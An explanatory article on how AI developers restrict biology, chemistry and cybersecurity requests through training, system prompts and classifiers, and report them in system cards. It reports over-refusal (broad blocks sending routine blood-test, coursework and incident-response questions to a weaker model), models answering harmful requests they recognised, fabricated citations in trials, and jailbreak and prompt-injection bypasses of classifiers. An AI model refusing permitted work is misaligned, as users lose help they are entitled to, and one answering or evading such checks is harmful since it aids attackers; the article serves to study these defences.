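# How AI developers restrict sensitive technical requests and report the restrictions in system cards

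## What request restrictions and system cards are

A request restriction is a limit that an AI developer places on how much a model will help with a certain kind of task. For technical users, the main restricted areas are biology, chemistry, cybersecurity, copying a model by collecting its answers, and building advanced AI. A user who runs into a restriction may get a refusal, get an answer from a weaker model, or learn that only vetted users have access. Developers describe these limits in system cards, documents they publish with a new model to report its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards.

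The developer Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 shows the practice in unusual detail. Both models use the same weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour), and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both. Fable 5 was released to everyone with added restrictions. Mythos 5 had some of those restrictions lifted and went only to vetted partners, at first the members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical software. Anthropic explained in a footnote to its launch announcement that the safeguards distinguish the two models and are the reason they have different names. When an automatic filter flags a request to Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's own applications, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said that the filters trigger in less than 5% of sessions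 on average.

On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions by the company's own figures, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The current version, Fable 5.2, was released on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again presents one underlying model under two names.

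### Between the request and the answer

A request reaches a model from a chat window, or from another company's software through an application programming interface (API). The developer's servers combine the request with the earlier conversation and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually does not see. The model then writes its answer a fragment at a time, computing each fragment from all the text before it, and the servers send the result back. The developer can intervene at six points, the first of which comes long before the user types anything.

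A developer can build restrictions into a model during training, either by removing material from the training text or by training the model to decline dangerous requests. OpenAI used classifiers and a word list to find and remove erotic text from GPT-4's training data, according to a passage of the GPT-4 system card that appears in *OpenAI*, an assessment of the company's disclosures by CRFM, a Stanford University research centre. When a model is trained to refuse, the behaviour is stored in its weights, so it works wherever the model runs, but changing it requires more training.

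The system prompt is much quicker to change. Anthropic found in testing that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. It largely fixed the problem by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, and left a more lasting fix to the training of future models. System prompts also supply facts. Willison (2026), a programmer, reproduced a passage that gives Claude the dates of the June suspension, which happened after the model's training data ends. System prompts influence a model's behavior but do not guarantee it, and a correction to the claude.ai prompt does not affect businesses that use the model through the API and write their own prompts.

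Developers can also apply restrictions within the exchange, by checking the request and the answer. Each check uses a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that judges whether the text falls in a restricted category. Developers check the answer as well because an innocent-looking request can lead to a harmful reply. Most of what is new in Fable 5's restrictions is at this stage. Because the classifiers are separate from the main model, Anthropic could switch some of them off for Mythos 5 without building a second model. It could also train an improved classifier during the June suspension, in response to a reported way around the old one.

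The fifth place is the account, where measures last beyond a single exchange. A clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement* allows Anthropic to throttle, suspend or end the access of a user who breaks its rules. Enforcement is harder when a business has built its own product on Claude, because many people may share one account. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* therefore invites such businesses to send a scrambled identifier for each user, which helps Anthropic trace violations more precisely. Some accounts also have wider access, such as those of the vetted partners who use Mythos 5.

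The last safeguard is review after the fact. Someone can split a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless, and a check that examines one request at a time may pass them all. Partly for this reason, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. The records help it detect attacks that run across many requests and find legitimate requests that the classifiers wrongly blocked. The company promised not to train models on the data, to log every instance of human access, and to delete the records after 30 days in almost all cases. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes an upcoming arrangement for customers who want no retention, in which automated monitoring runs on records that stay in the customer's own systems.

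Anthropic uses these measures together because it considers none of them sufficient alone. Security engineers call this approach defence in depth. The combination adds little protection beyond that of a single layer if the layers fail for the same reasons, for example if the same way of disguising a request gets past both the model's training and the classifier.

### Dual use

Restrictions are hard to design in technical fields, where harmful requests often look like legitimate ones because the knowledge is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes.

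Suppose the owner of a small online shop gives a model the code for the shop's login page and asks whether it has any security flaws. A capable model replies that the page passes whatever a visitor types straight to the customer database, so a carefully worded entry could let a stranger in without a password, and it suggests a fix. The owner makes the change and the shop is safer. If a thief obtained the same code and asked the same question, the same answer would show the thief how to break in. The two cases differ only in who is asking and what they will do next, which a classifier can't determine from the text alone.

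A developer must therefore decide what to do with requests that it cannot classify as harmless or harmful. For Fable 5, Anthropic treated the search for security vulnerabilities as ambiguous and set its classifiers to block it, along with clearly dangerous requests such as building a chain of software exploits (working methods of attack). It also blocked some requests that it considered probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one, and it made this safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch. The shop owner's question might well go to Opus 4.8 instead. That need not be a great loss, since the older model can also find many ordinary flaws.

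The June suspension arose from a disagreement about this kind of request. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic held that this was routine defensive work. Its tests found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The government had acted on the researchers' report before those tests were complete. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this bypass gave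 an attacker little that was new, but it comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake, and does not show what other bypasses might yield.

### System cards and neighbouring documents

The system card descends from the model card, a short document that Mitchell and co-authors proposed in 2019 for reporting a trained model's intended uses, performance and limits. Samadi traces its development from there in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (2026). In 2022 Meta published a prototype "system card" for the ranking of Instagram posts, arguing that a description of any one model leaves out a product's many other models, rules and design choices. In *System Cards Go Hard*, Fakier tentatively identifies OpenAI's card for its image generator DALL-E 2, also from 2022, as the first for a generative model. OpenAI published a card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic later adopted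 the format.

The name still varies between developers, and Google DeepMind often publishes much the same content as a "model card". Model cards were meant to be short, but the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages. The wider scope of a system card is important for studying restrictions because a description of the weights alone would not distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5.

Three other kinds of document deal with the same restrictions, and readers easily confuse them with system cards.

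| Document | What it covers | When it appears | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | What users may and may not do with the developer's models | Standing rules | Anthropic's Usage Policy |
| Safety framework | Which dangerous capabilities call for which protections | Standing policy, with revisions | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
| Risk report | The overall risk from all the developer's models, given its safeguards | Periodically | Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 |
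| System card | One new model or closely related group, and how it changes the picture of risk | With each major release | The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

A usage policy sets rules that users must follow, and a restriction is one way to enforce them. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a single team that writes the policy, influences training, tests for harmful outputs and enforces the rules in real time. Even so, a policy can forbid things that no classifier is designed to detect, and a classifier can block things that the policy allows, as in the shop owner's case.

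A safety framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require the developer to add protections. The system card reports where a new model stands against these thresholds. For example, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) included a scorecard that rated the model's risks from low to critical, and the rule that OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place.

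Biology shows how the documents fit together in the Fable 5 release. Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for this field. The lower one is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of biological or chemical weapons. In the system card, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached this threshold and applied the matching protections, including the kind of classifiers its recent models already had. The higher threshold is for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached it, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It still added new classifiers to restrict Fable 5's help with advanced biology, and left a fuller discussion of the remaining danger to a later risk report. A reader of the framework alone would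 not have expected these new classifiers, because they address the danger covered by the higher threshold.

Judgements from the risk report can also appear in the card. The card for Fable 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour (the model acting against its developer's intentions) as low, up from very low. To explain the change, Anthropic referred readers to the August risk report, which gives the longer argument for the new rating, and to recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

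The developer writes all four documents, chooses the tests, describes the results and decides what to leave out. Samadi argues that a card supports outside scrutiny when readers can trace how a test leads to a claim about safety, and that a weak card gives the conclusion without enough of the steps behind it. The GPT-4 card did fairly well in one respect, since OpenAI admitted in it that its examples were selective and many of its evaluations incomplete. These admissions are useful, but they don't replace testing by outsiders.

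A reader of any system card therefore has to ask whether the restriction works and whether an outsider can tell from the document what it does. The answers can differ, because a developer can describe an ineffective filter clearly or say almost nothing about an effective one. The second question can be hard to answer even when the developer discloses a lot. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 named three areas in which its new classifiers would act: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the copying of the model. The system card listed a fourth, work that would accelerate frontier AI development. Two days after the release, Anthropic changed how the fourth restriction behaved and rewrote the passages about it, noting the revision in a changelog at the front of the card. Someone who had read only the announcement would not have known that this restriction existed, and someone who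 had saved the first version of the card would have had an outdated description of it.

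## Deciding which requests to restrict

Anthropic chose the Fable 5 restrictions in roughly four steps. It named a threat, tested the model with its safeguards off, compared the results with a capability threshold, and listed which tasks the classifiers should block and which they should allow. In both biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic added restrictions that its thresholds did not require.

### Naming a threat

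A developer has to specify both the harm it fears and who the attacker is, because an answer that is useless to an expert can be decisive for a beginner. It then tries to measure uplift, the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other sources already offer. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic concentrates on attacks with the largest consequences and asks whether a model can help someone through the whole series of difficult steps. Under this approach, a correct answer to one alarming question counts for little, because an attempt to make a weapon can fail at many other points.

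Anthropic's two thresholds in this field cover different attackers. CB-1, the lower one, concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists.

The broad biology restrictions on Fable 5 were mainly a response to the well-resourced team. At launch, Anthropic said it had reason to worry about such groups and that models had become better at real scientific work. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

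Cyberattackers are more numerous, and many of them want money. Anthropic was worried about models finding and exploiting software flaws, and about "agentic hacking", in which a model carries out several stages of an attack itself, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next.

### The biology and chemistry evidence

A model that refuses dangerous questions will look less capable than it is. Anthropic therefore ran most of its human trials on an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, which lacked the usual training to decline harmful requests. Even this version considered refusing or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

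| Trial | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Defence against an engineered plant disease | Six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models | Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
| Planning a catastrophic biological attack | Five teams of three: a PhD biologist, an operations expert and a skilled model user | Moderate to high uplift on most steps, but critical gaps in every plan |
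| Planning a novel chemical weapon | Seven PhD chemists with the model and three with only the internet | Moderate uplift overall, and significantly better results than the internet-only group |

The plant disease exercise produced the strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on this fungus or on resistance to it. The other three were general microbiologists. If the generalists could win, that would suggest the model had made up for the knowledge they lacked. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

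With only six teams, however, one unusually good generalist could change the result. All the teams had the model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate, not a measured difference. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five biologists, the specialists did slightly better. The graders still could not reliably tell specialists' work from generalists', and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Together, the two exercises support the claim that the model closes much of the expertise gap on this kind of planning task, but they are too small to show that it closes the gap completely. The chemistry trial's comparison group was also small, with only three people.

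Automated tests add larger samples but are further from real weapons work. On a virology test that includes images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. Another test, which 57 skilled people had also taken, involved predicting and designing RNA sequences with little information about what they did. Mythos 5 exceeded the 90th percentile of the human participants on prediction, and one of its eight design attempts beat the best human. Anthropic described such tests as early indicators that measure skills necessary but not sufficient for designing dangerous organisms.

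In the trials, experts also found that the model invented citations and data, made arithmetic errors and produced over-optimistic plans. It often identified a scientific flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway. It recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced an idea that reviewers considered new.

Anthropic treated the model as CB-1. It admitted that it was hard to be fully confident of this, but said that it would classify a model this strong as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. The protections for CB-1 models included classifiers, controls on who could be exempt from them, and security against theft of model weights.

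Anthropic reversed the burden of proof for CB-2. It concluded that Mythos 5 was close to the threshold but fell short because its ideas were weak and its strategic judgement was poor. The company also considered that AI tends to do worse in practice than on well-defined tests, and that users need considerable expertise to get the best scientific work out of a model. The need for expertise is only partly reassuring, because the attacker in the CB-2 scenario is a well-resourced team that may have it. Anthropic also could not check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work, so the danger could be higher or lower than it judged.

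The definition of the threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. Anyone comparing verdicts on models from different months should check which wording applied to each, though the wording for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is nearly identical.

### The cybersecurity evidence

Anthropic sorts cyber risk into two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack methods but depends on people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model can carry out whole operations autonomously, develop new offensive techniques, and adapt to keep its access to a system. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in Tier 1.

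In its developer's tests, run with the safeguards off, Mythos 5 was modestly better than Opus 4.8 at reproducing flaws and far better at exploiting them. A developer who wanted to withhold only what the new model added would therefore start with exploits. Given a general description of a known flaw, Mythos 5 reproduced it in 83.8% of 1,507 tasks, against 78.1% for Opus 4.8. The lead was somewhat larger when the models had to look for flaws without a description. Mythos 5 caused a memory crash or worse in 80.0% of targets, against 61.5% for Opus 4.8. In another test, the models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, into working exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

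The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that early versions of Mythos 5 completed a simulated attack on a small company network in six of ten attempts. No model the institute had tested could complete an attack on a similar network with some basic defences added, and neither simulation included human defenders. These results fit Tier 1, but the line between Tier 1 and Tier 2 is not sharp, because the model finished an operation by itself on a weak enough network. By September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was getting closer to Tier 2, though the company had not yet seen novel offensive capability.

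### Going beyond the thresholds

Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked a wide range of cyber work, in addition to using the narrower weapons classifiers called for under CB-1. No crossed threshold triggered the biology and chemistry rerouting, the cyber blocks, or the restriction on frontier AI development.

In biology, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on novel weapons and might already replace a world-class expert in a few areas. Neither ability amounts to the general substitution for experts that defines CB-2, but both are dangerous. In cybersecurity, Anthropic said only that the model's performance was strong enough to justify extra protection.

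Speed was another reason. A narrow classifier takes time to train because it has to learn exactly which requests to block. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a better biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. The company chose to release early with a crude block and refine it afterwards. This is reasonable if the refinement follows, though biologists are the most affected in the meantime.

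A published threshold lets outsiders predict what a developer will do and complain if it doesn't do it. If the developer restricts requests before a model reaches the threshold, based on a general sense that the model is worrying, outsiders can't tell in advance which restrictions to expect or what evidence would lead the developer to remove them. But a developer that waited for the model to reach the threshold would have to ignore a danger that its own tests had found.

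### How OpenAI and Google get from threshold to restriction

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two levels, High and Critical, for each main area of risk. In biology and chemistry, they resemble Anthropic's two levels. High covers helping novices with known threats, and Critical includes helping experts with highly dangerous novel ones. In cybersecurity, a model can reach High by automating the work of finding and exploiting operationally useful flaws, even if it cannot run a whole campaign. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

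In July 2025, OpenAI labeled ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as High in biology as a precaution, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic did much the same with CB-1, but with CB-2 it added restrictions without changing the label. Changing the label ties the restrictions to a published rule, but it also makes the label a less exact record of the test results.

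The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also treats certain test results as an early warning that a model may be approaching a level, so that work on protections can begin before the model reaches it. If a model reaches a misuse level, Google must prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A company governance body must approve the safety case before general release.

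The three frameworks describe what a model can do, but none of them lists requests to block. Someone still has to translate these descriptions into rules for a classifier about what a user may ask.

### The four-way cyber list

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity tasks by how useful they are to attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
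|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Creating ransomware; evading antivirus software; sabotaging a water or power system | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits; penetration testing (an authorised attack on a client's systems) | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
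| Benign use | Secure coding; analysing logs; taking malware apart to learn how it works | Allow, though some blocks will occur by mistake |

The categories depend more on the task than on the subject. For example, studying malware is classed as benign, but debugging it is prohibited. Some prohibited tasks also have legitimate uses. Defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software, but Anthropic prohibits it because the potential harm is high and the technique is common in real attacks. The list excludes a few related activities, such as cheating in games and solving captchas.

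Five invented requests show how the sorting works:

| Request | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the flaw that a scanner found in this login page | Benign use | Someone has already identified the flaw |
| List the servers that this company exposes to the internet | Low-risk dual use | The information is public, though it could help to plan an attack |
| Write an exploit for this memory bug, for a test that the client has authorised | High-risk dual use | The work is legitimate if the authorisation is real, which the text cannot prove |
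| Change this program so that antivirus software misses it | Prohibited use | The change helps attackers far more than defenders |
| Find the security flaws in this code | Low-risk or high-risk dual use | The category depends on how hard the flaws are to find |

The last request is harder to classify. Anthropic wanted to block "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, meaning finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, and to treat other vulnerability finding as low-risk. But nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until it has been found, so the request gives a classifier little information about which kind it is.

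For Fable 5.1, Anthropic drew a clearer line. It allowed all users to look for flaws in source code, the code programmers write, but continued to block searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form that companies usually distribute. This favors defenders, who generally have their own source code, over attackers, who often have only the binary. The rule will still block some legitimate work, such as a researcher examining an old program whose source code is lost, and it won't prevent attackers from looking for flaws in open-source projects.

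### The safety margin

A list of tasks defines the intended boundary, but a classifier will misjudge some requests on either side of it. Developers decide separately how large a safety margin to allow for these mistakes.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier screens 1,000 requests, 10 of which are harmful. At one setting, it blocks 8 of the harmful requests and 20 harmless ones. At a stricter setting, it blocks all 10 harmful requests and 140 harmless ones. Whether blocking two more harmful requests justifies blocking 120 more harmless ones depends on how much harm those two could cause and how much worse the fallback model's answers are.

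The margin also protects somewhat against jailbreaks. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks shift the boundary only a little, so a user who succeeds gets an answer that was probably harmless anyway. It placed the Amazon researchers' technique in this group. The classifier it trained during the June suspension blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

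Fable 5.1's benchmark results give a rough measure of how much restrictions reduce performance on ordinary work. The software blogger paddo (2026) noted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. In a footnote, Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards acting on tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. The gap does not show how much a typical user loses, because the benchmark is not a sample of what customers do.

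A more accurate classifier can catch the same harmful requests while blocking fewer harmless ones, so developers can reduce false positives without narrowing the margin. Anthropic again chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cyber ability, but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

### Blocking topics and ignoring alternatives

A common error is to block a whole topic when only certain tasks within it are dangerous. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked, including questions about blood test results as well as attempts to design a virus. Anthropic knowingly chose this broad block as a temporary measure. To narrow it, the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier targets, described harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained it. The version released on 7 August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%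 in Anthropic's testing and allowed questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework.

Anthropic continued to block requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design that it considered dual-use, so Fable 5 was still unsuitable for professional biology research. Describing tasks more precisely is hard to use as a way to narrow these restrictions further, because the legitimate task is sometimes the dangerous one. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom. In these cases the developer needs to know who is asking. In November, Anthropic kept strong biology and cyber safeguards on Fable 5.2 and directed organisations in both fields to apply for Mythos.

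Cybersecurity users reported a similar problem at launch. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the security training organisation SANS Institute, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine incident response, detection and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic included incident response and log analysis under benign use in the list it published a few weeks later. Lee was one tester describing first impressions, but his experience suggests that the classifiers responded more to the subject of security than to the tasks on the list.

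The other error is to treat a task as dangerous when weaker public models can already do it. Blocking the task then barely hinders attackers, who can use those models instead, but it denies defenders the better model they preferred. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have greatly helped an attacker. Every scanner now detects it, so the same ability adds nothing. A list of restricted tasks therefore goes out of date even if the model stays the same.

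Two models may find the same flaw in one test even though one is much faster, cheaper or more reliable across thousands of programs, so a match on a few examples does not prove that the stronger model adds nothing. And if every developer measures its model against what its competitors have released, each careless release lowers the standard for the rest. OpenAI's 2025 framework avoids this in its High threshold for biology by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. But a fixed baseline can lead a developer to restrict help that anyone can now get from another model.

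## Building the restriction: trained refusals and classifiers

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all enforce their restrictions on tasks by combining trained refusals with separate classifiers. They use both largely because each method misses requests that the other can catch.

### From a written policy to a trained refusal

Training a model to refuse starts with a written specification. At OpenAI, each category of sensitive request, such as illicit wrongdoing or privacy, has its own specification of what makes an answer safe or unsafe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how the company turns these specifications into training examples.

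Engineers first attach the relevant specification to each request and tell a reasoning model to consult the specification as it writes out its working and then answers. A second model, also given the specification, filters out examples with unsafe answers. The engineers then remove the specification from the remaining requests and train a new model on the requests, working and answers. Because the working refers to the specification, the new model learns to apply the rules even when the prompt doesn't include them.

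The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers many requests, another model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In older refusal training, the score depended on whether the model had correctly complied or refused, so the model learned to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. Anthropic says that when its checks find harmful outputs, its safeguards staff can work with the training teams to update the scoring models. But a flat refusal can be the wrong response in some cases, such as conversations about self-harm, on which Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, an online crisis support organisation.

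Sorting requests into two groups works well when the user is openly malicious, but badly when the wording hides the purpose. Yuan and colleagues showed this by giving o3, an OpenAI model trained in the older way, two versions of a question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. Both asked for the same technical details, but o3 fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that opened by asking how to light the material. Since the material is common in fireworks, neither version proves bad intent, and anyone who got the refusal could have rewritten the question and tried again.

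### Grading the answer instead of the request

OpenAI introduced its replacement, safe-completion training, with GPT-5 in August 2025. This method grades the safety of what the model writes. In the first stage, the model learns to choose between three responses: answering a harmless question directly, giving a high-level answer without operational detail when the subject is restricted, and refusing with a reason and suggested alternatives.

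In the reinforcement learning stage, each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

An answer can score high on helpfulness directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering a useful alternative. The scores below are invented to show how the formula treats four possible answers to one dual-use question.

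| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions with a few details left out | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| General explanation and a safer way to proceed | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| One-line refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the two scores gives the model no credit for a helpful but dangerous answer, whereas adding them would give it some. Multiplying also makes a one-line refusal a poor choice. When GPT-5 received the engineering version of the pyrotechnics question, it declined to give figures, pointed to fireworks safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template with no numbers.

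OpenAI had to rewrite its policy to match. Its rules on wrongdoing used to depend on whether a request sought advice or instructions, and now depend on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, for example by giving step-by-step procedures or helping to fix a failed attempt. The model now answers a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. Intent still matters when it is explicit. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to someone else.

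To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They gave both versions about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and collected four answers to each. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on plainly benign or malicious ones. It was also more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe. A comparison of o3 with GPT-5 gave similar results, though those two models differ in many other ways. The controlled comparison is good evidence that the change in training caused the improvement. But OpenAI's models did much of the grading, against OpenAI's policy, so the results can't show whether the policy sets the right limits.

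The method suits questions that have a useful general answer, but many technical requests do not have one. If a programmer asks a model to find the flaw in a piece of code, general advice on secure coding is safe but nearly useless, while naming the flaw gives away all the dangerous information. For requests like this, the developer must still decide whether the model should help at all.

OpenAI still trains its models this way. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures the model's safety mainly by its rate of safe completions, which covers its actions with tools as well as its text. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Other researchers have tried to get similar behaviour without retraining. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, as it writes. This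 method keeps the refusal but steers it towards an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Putting the policy in the system prompt

A developer can also give the model the policy each time it answers. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (August 2025) is an early and fairly full account of this approach. xAI put a basic refusal policy in the system prompt, along with a warning about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's restrictions. The company observed the model reasoning explicitly about the policy before answering, and reported that the model refused many more harmful requests as a result.

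xAI tested this on thousands of harmful queries in several languages, with another model grading the answers. With its safeguards in place, the version of Grok 4 for business customers answered almost none of them, and at most 1% when the testers added a jailbreak. It did less well on AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks for models that use tools, where it carried out 14%. xAI did not publish matching rates for the model without the policy, so readers can't tell how much of the result came from the prompt and how much from training.

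Under xAI's policy, Grok 4 should decline requests that show clear intent to cause serious harm. xAI considers this precise because the model doesn't refuse users who are merely curious. But the same test of intent allowed o3 to answer the pyrotechnics question when it was worded neutrally.

Business customers usually write their own system prompts, so for a later model xAI began every system prompt in its API with a fixed reminder of the policy (xAI, *Grok 4 Fast Model Card*, 2025). It also trained that model on demonstrations of correct refusals and filtered incoming requests.

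### Why developers add a separate layer

A model can recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. In tests in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the queries it had correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. The finding still explains why a second system can help even if it is no better at recognising harmful requests. The main model has to balance the risk of harm against its training to be helpful, whereas a classifier only has to label content as harmful or not.

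Refusal training has also worked better in conversation than in longer tasks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of zero for harmful questions in chat and no more than 2% with jailbreaks, but 30% on AgentHarm, which tests harmful tasks that a model carries out with tools. Such a task may consist of many small steps, few of which resemble the requests that the model learned to refuse. xAI said it would keep exploring further measures, including real-time monitoring.

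Changes in training can also weaken refusals without the developer intending it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's current flagship before its release in November. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with its biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests to evade screening, although earlier OpenAI models tested in the same way had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so users would have had some protection even if nobody had noticed the problem, but almost all of it would have come from one layer.

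A separate filter can be weak too. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's filter on incoming requests missed 3% of restricted biology questions and almost no restricted chemistry questions. When testers added a prompt injection, meaning text planted to mislead an AI system, the filter missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry questions. It seems to be much less effective against disguised requests, which are the ones a determined attacker would send.

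### How a classifier learns the boundary

In early 2025, Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a detailed account of how to build a stronger filter. The method begins with a written list of permitted and restricted content, called a constitution. In the paper's chemistry example, the harmless list includes common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The harmful list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production.

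The list of harmless categories matters as much as the list of harmful ones. A classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry could learn to flag chemistry in general. Sharma and colleagues found that naming the permitted categories was essential to limiting unnecessary refusals. Anthropic similarly described harmless uses in detail to narrow Fable 5's biology block.

The list becomes training data in several steps:

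1. A helpful-only model (one without refusal training) writes requests for every category on the list.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
4. A model that has read descriptions of jailbreaks invents new attacks, including some that run over several turns.
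5. The researchers add a large pool of ordinary, harmless text, which they collected from contractors and not from customers.

Nearly all of this material is synthetic, so the developer doesn't have to wait for real attackers to supply examples. If a new danger appears, staff can add a category to the list and regenerate the data. The weakness is that the classifier learns from harmful requests generated by a model, and real ones may differ.

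Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this data. One reads the request before the main model answers. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it and, after each token (a word or part of a word), scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the score passes a cut-off, the system stops the answer.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier's score for an answer about cleaning products rises from 0.02 to 0.05, then to 0.31 and 0.74, as the text moves from storage advice to a dangerous mixture. With a cut-off of 0.6, the system stops the answer when the score reaches 0.74. With a cut-off of 0.8, the answer would continue. Moving the cut-off is the simplest way to widen or narrow the safety margin because it requires no retraining.

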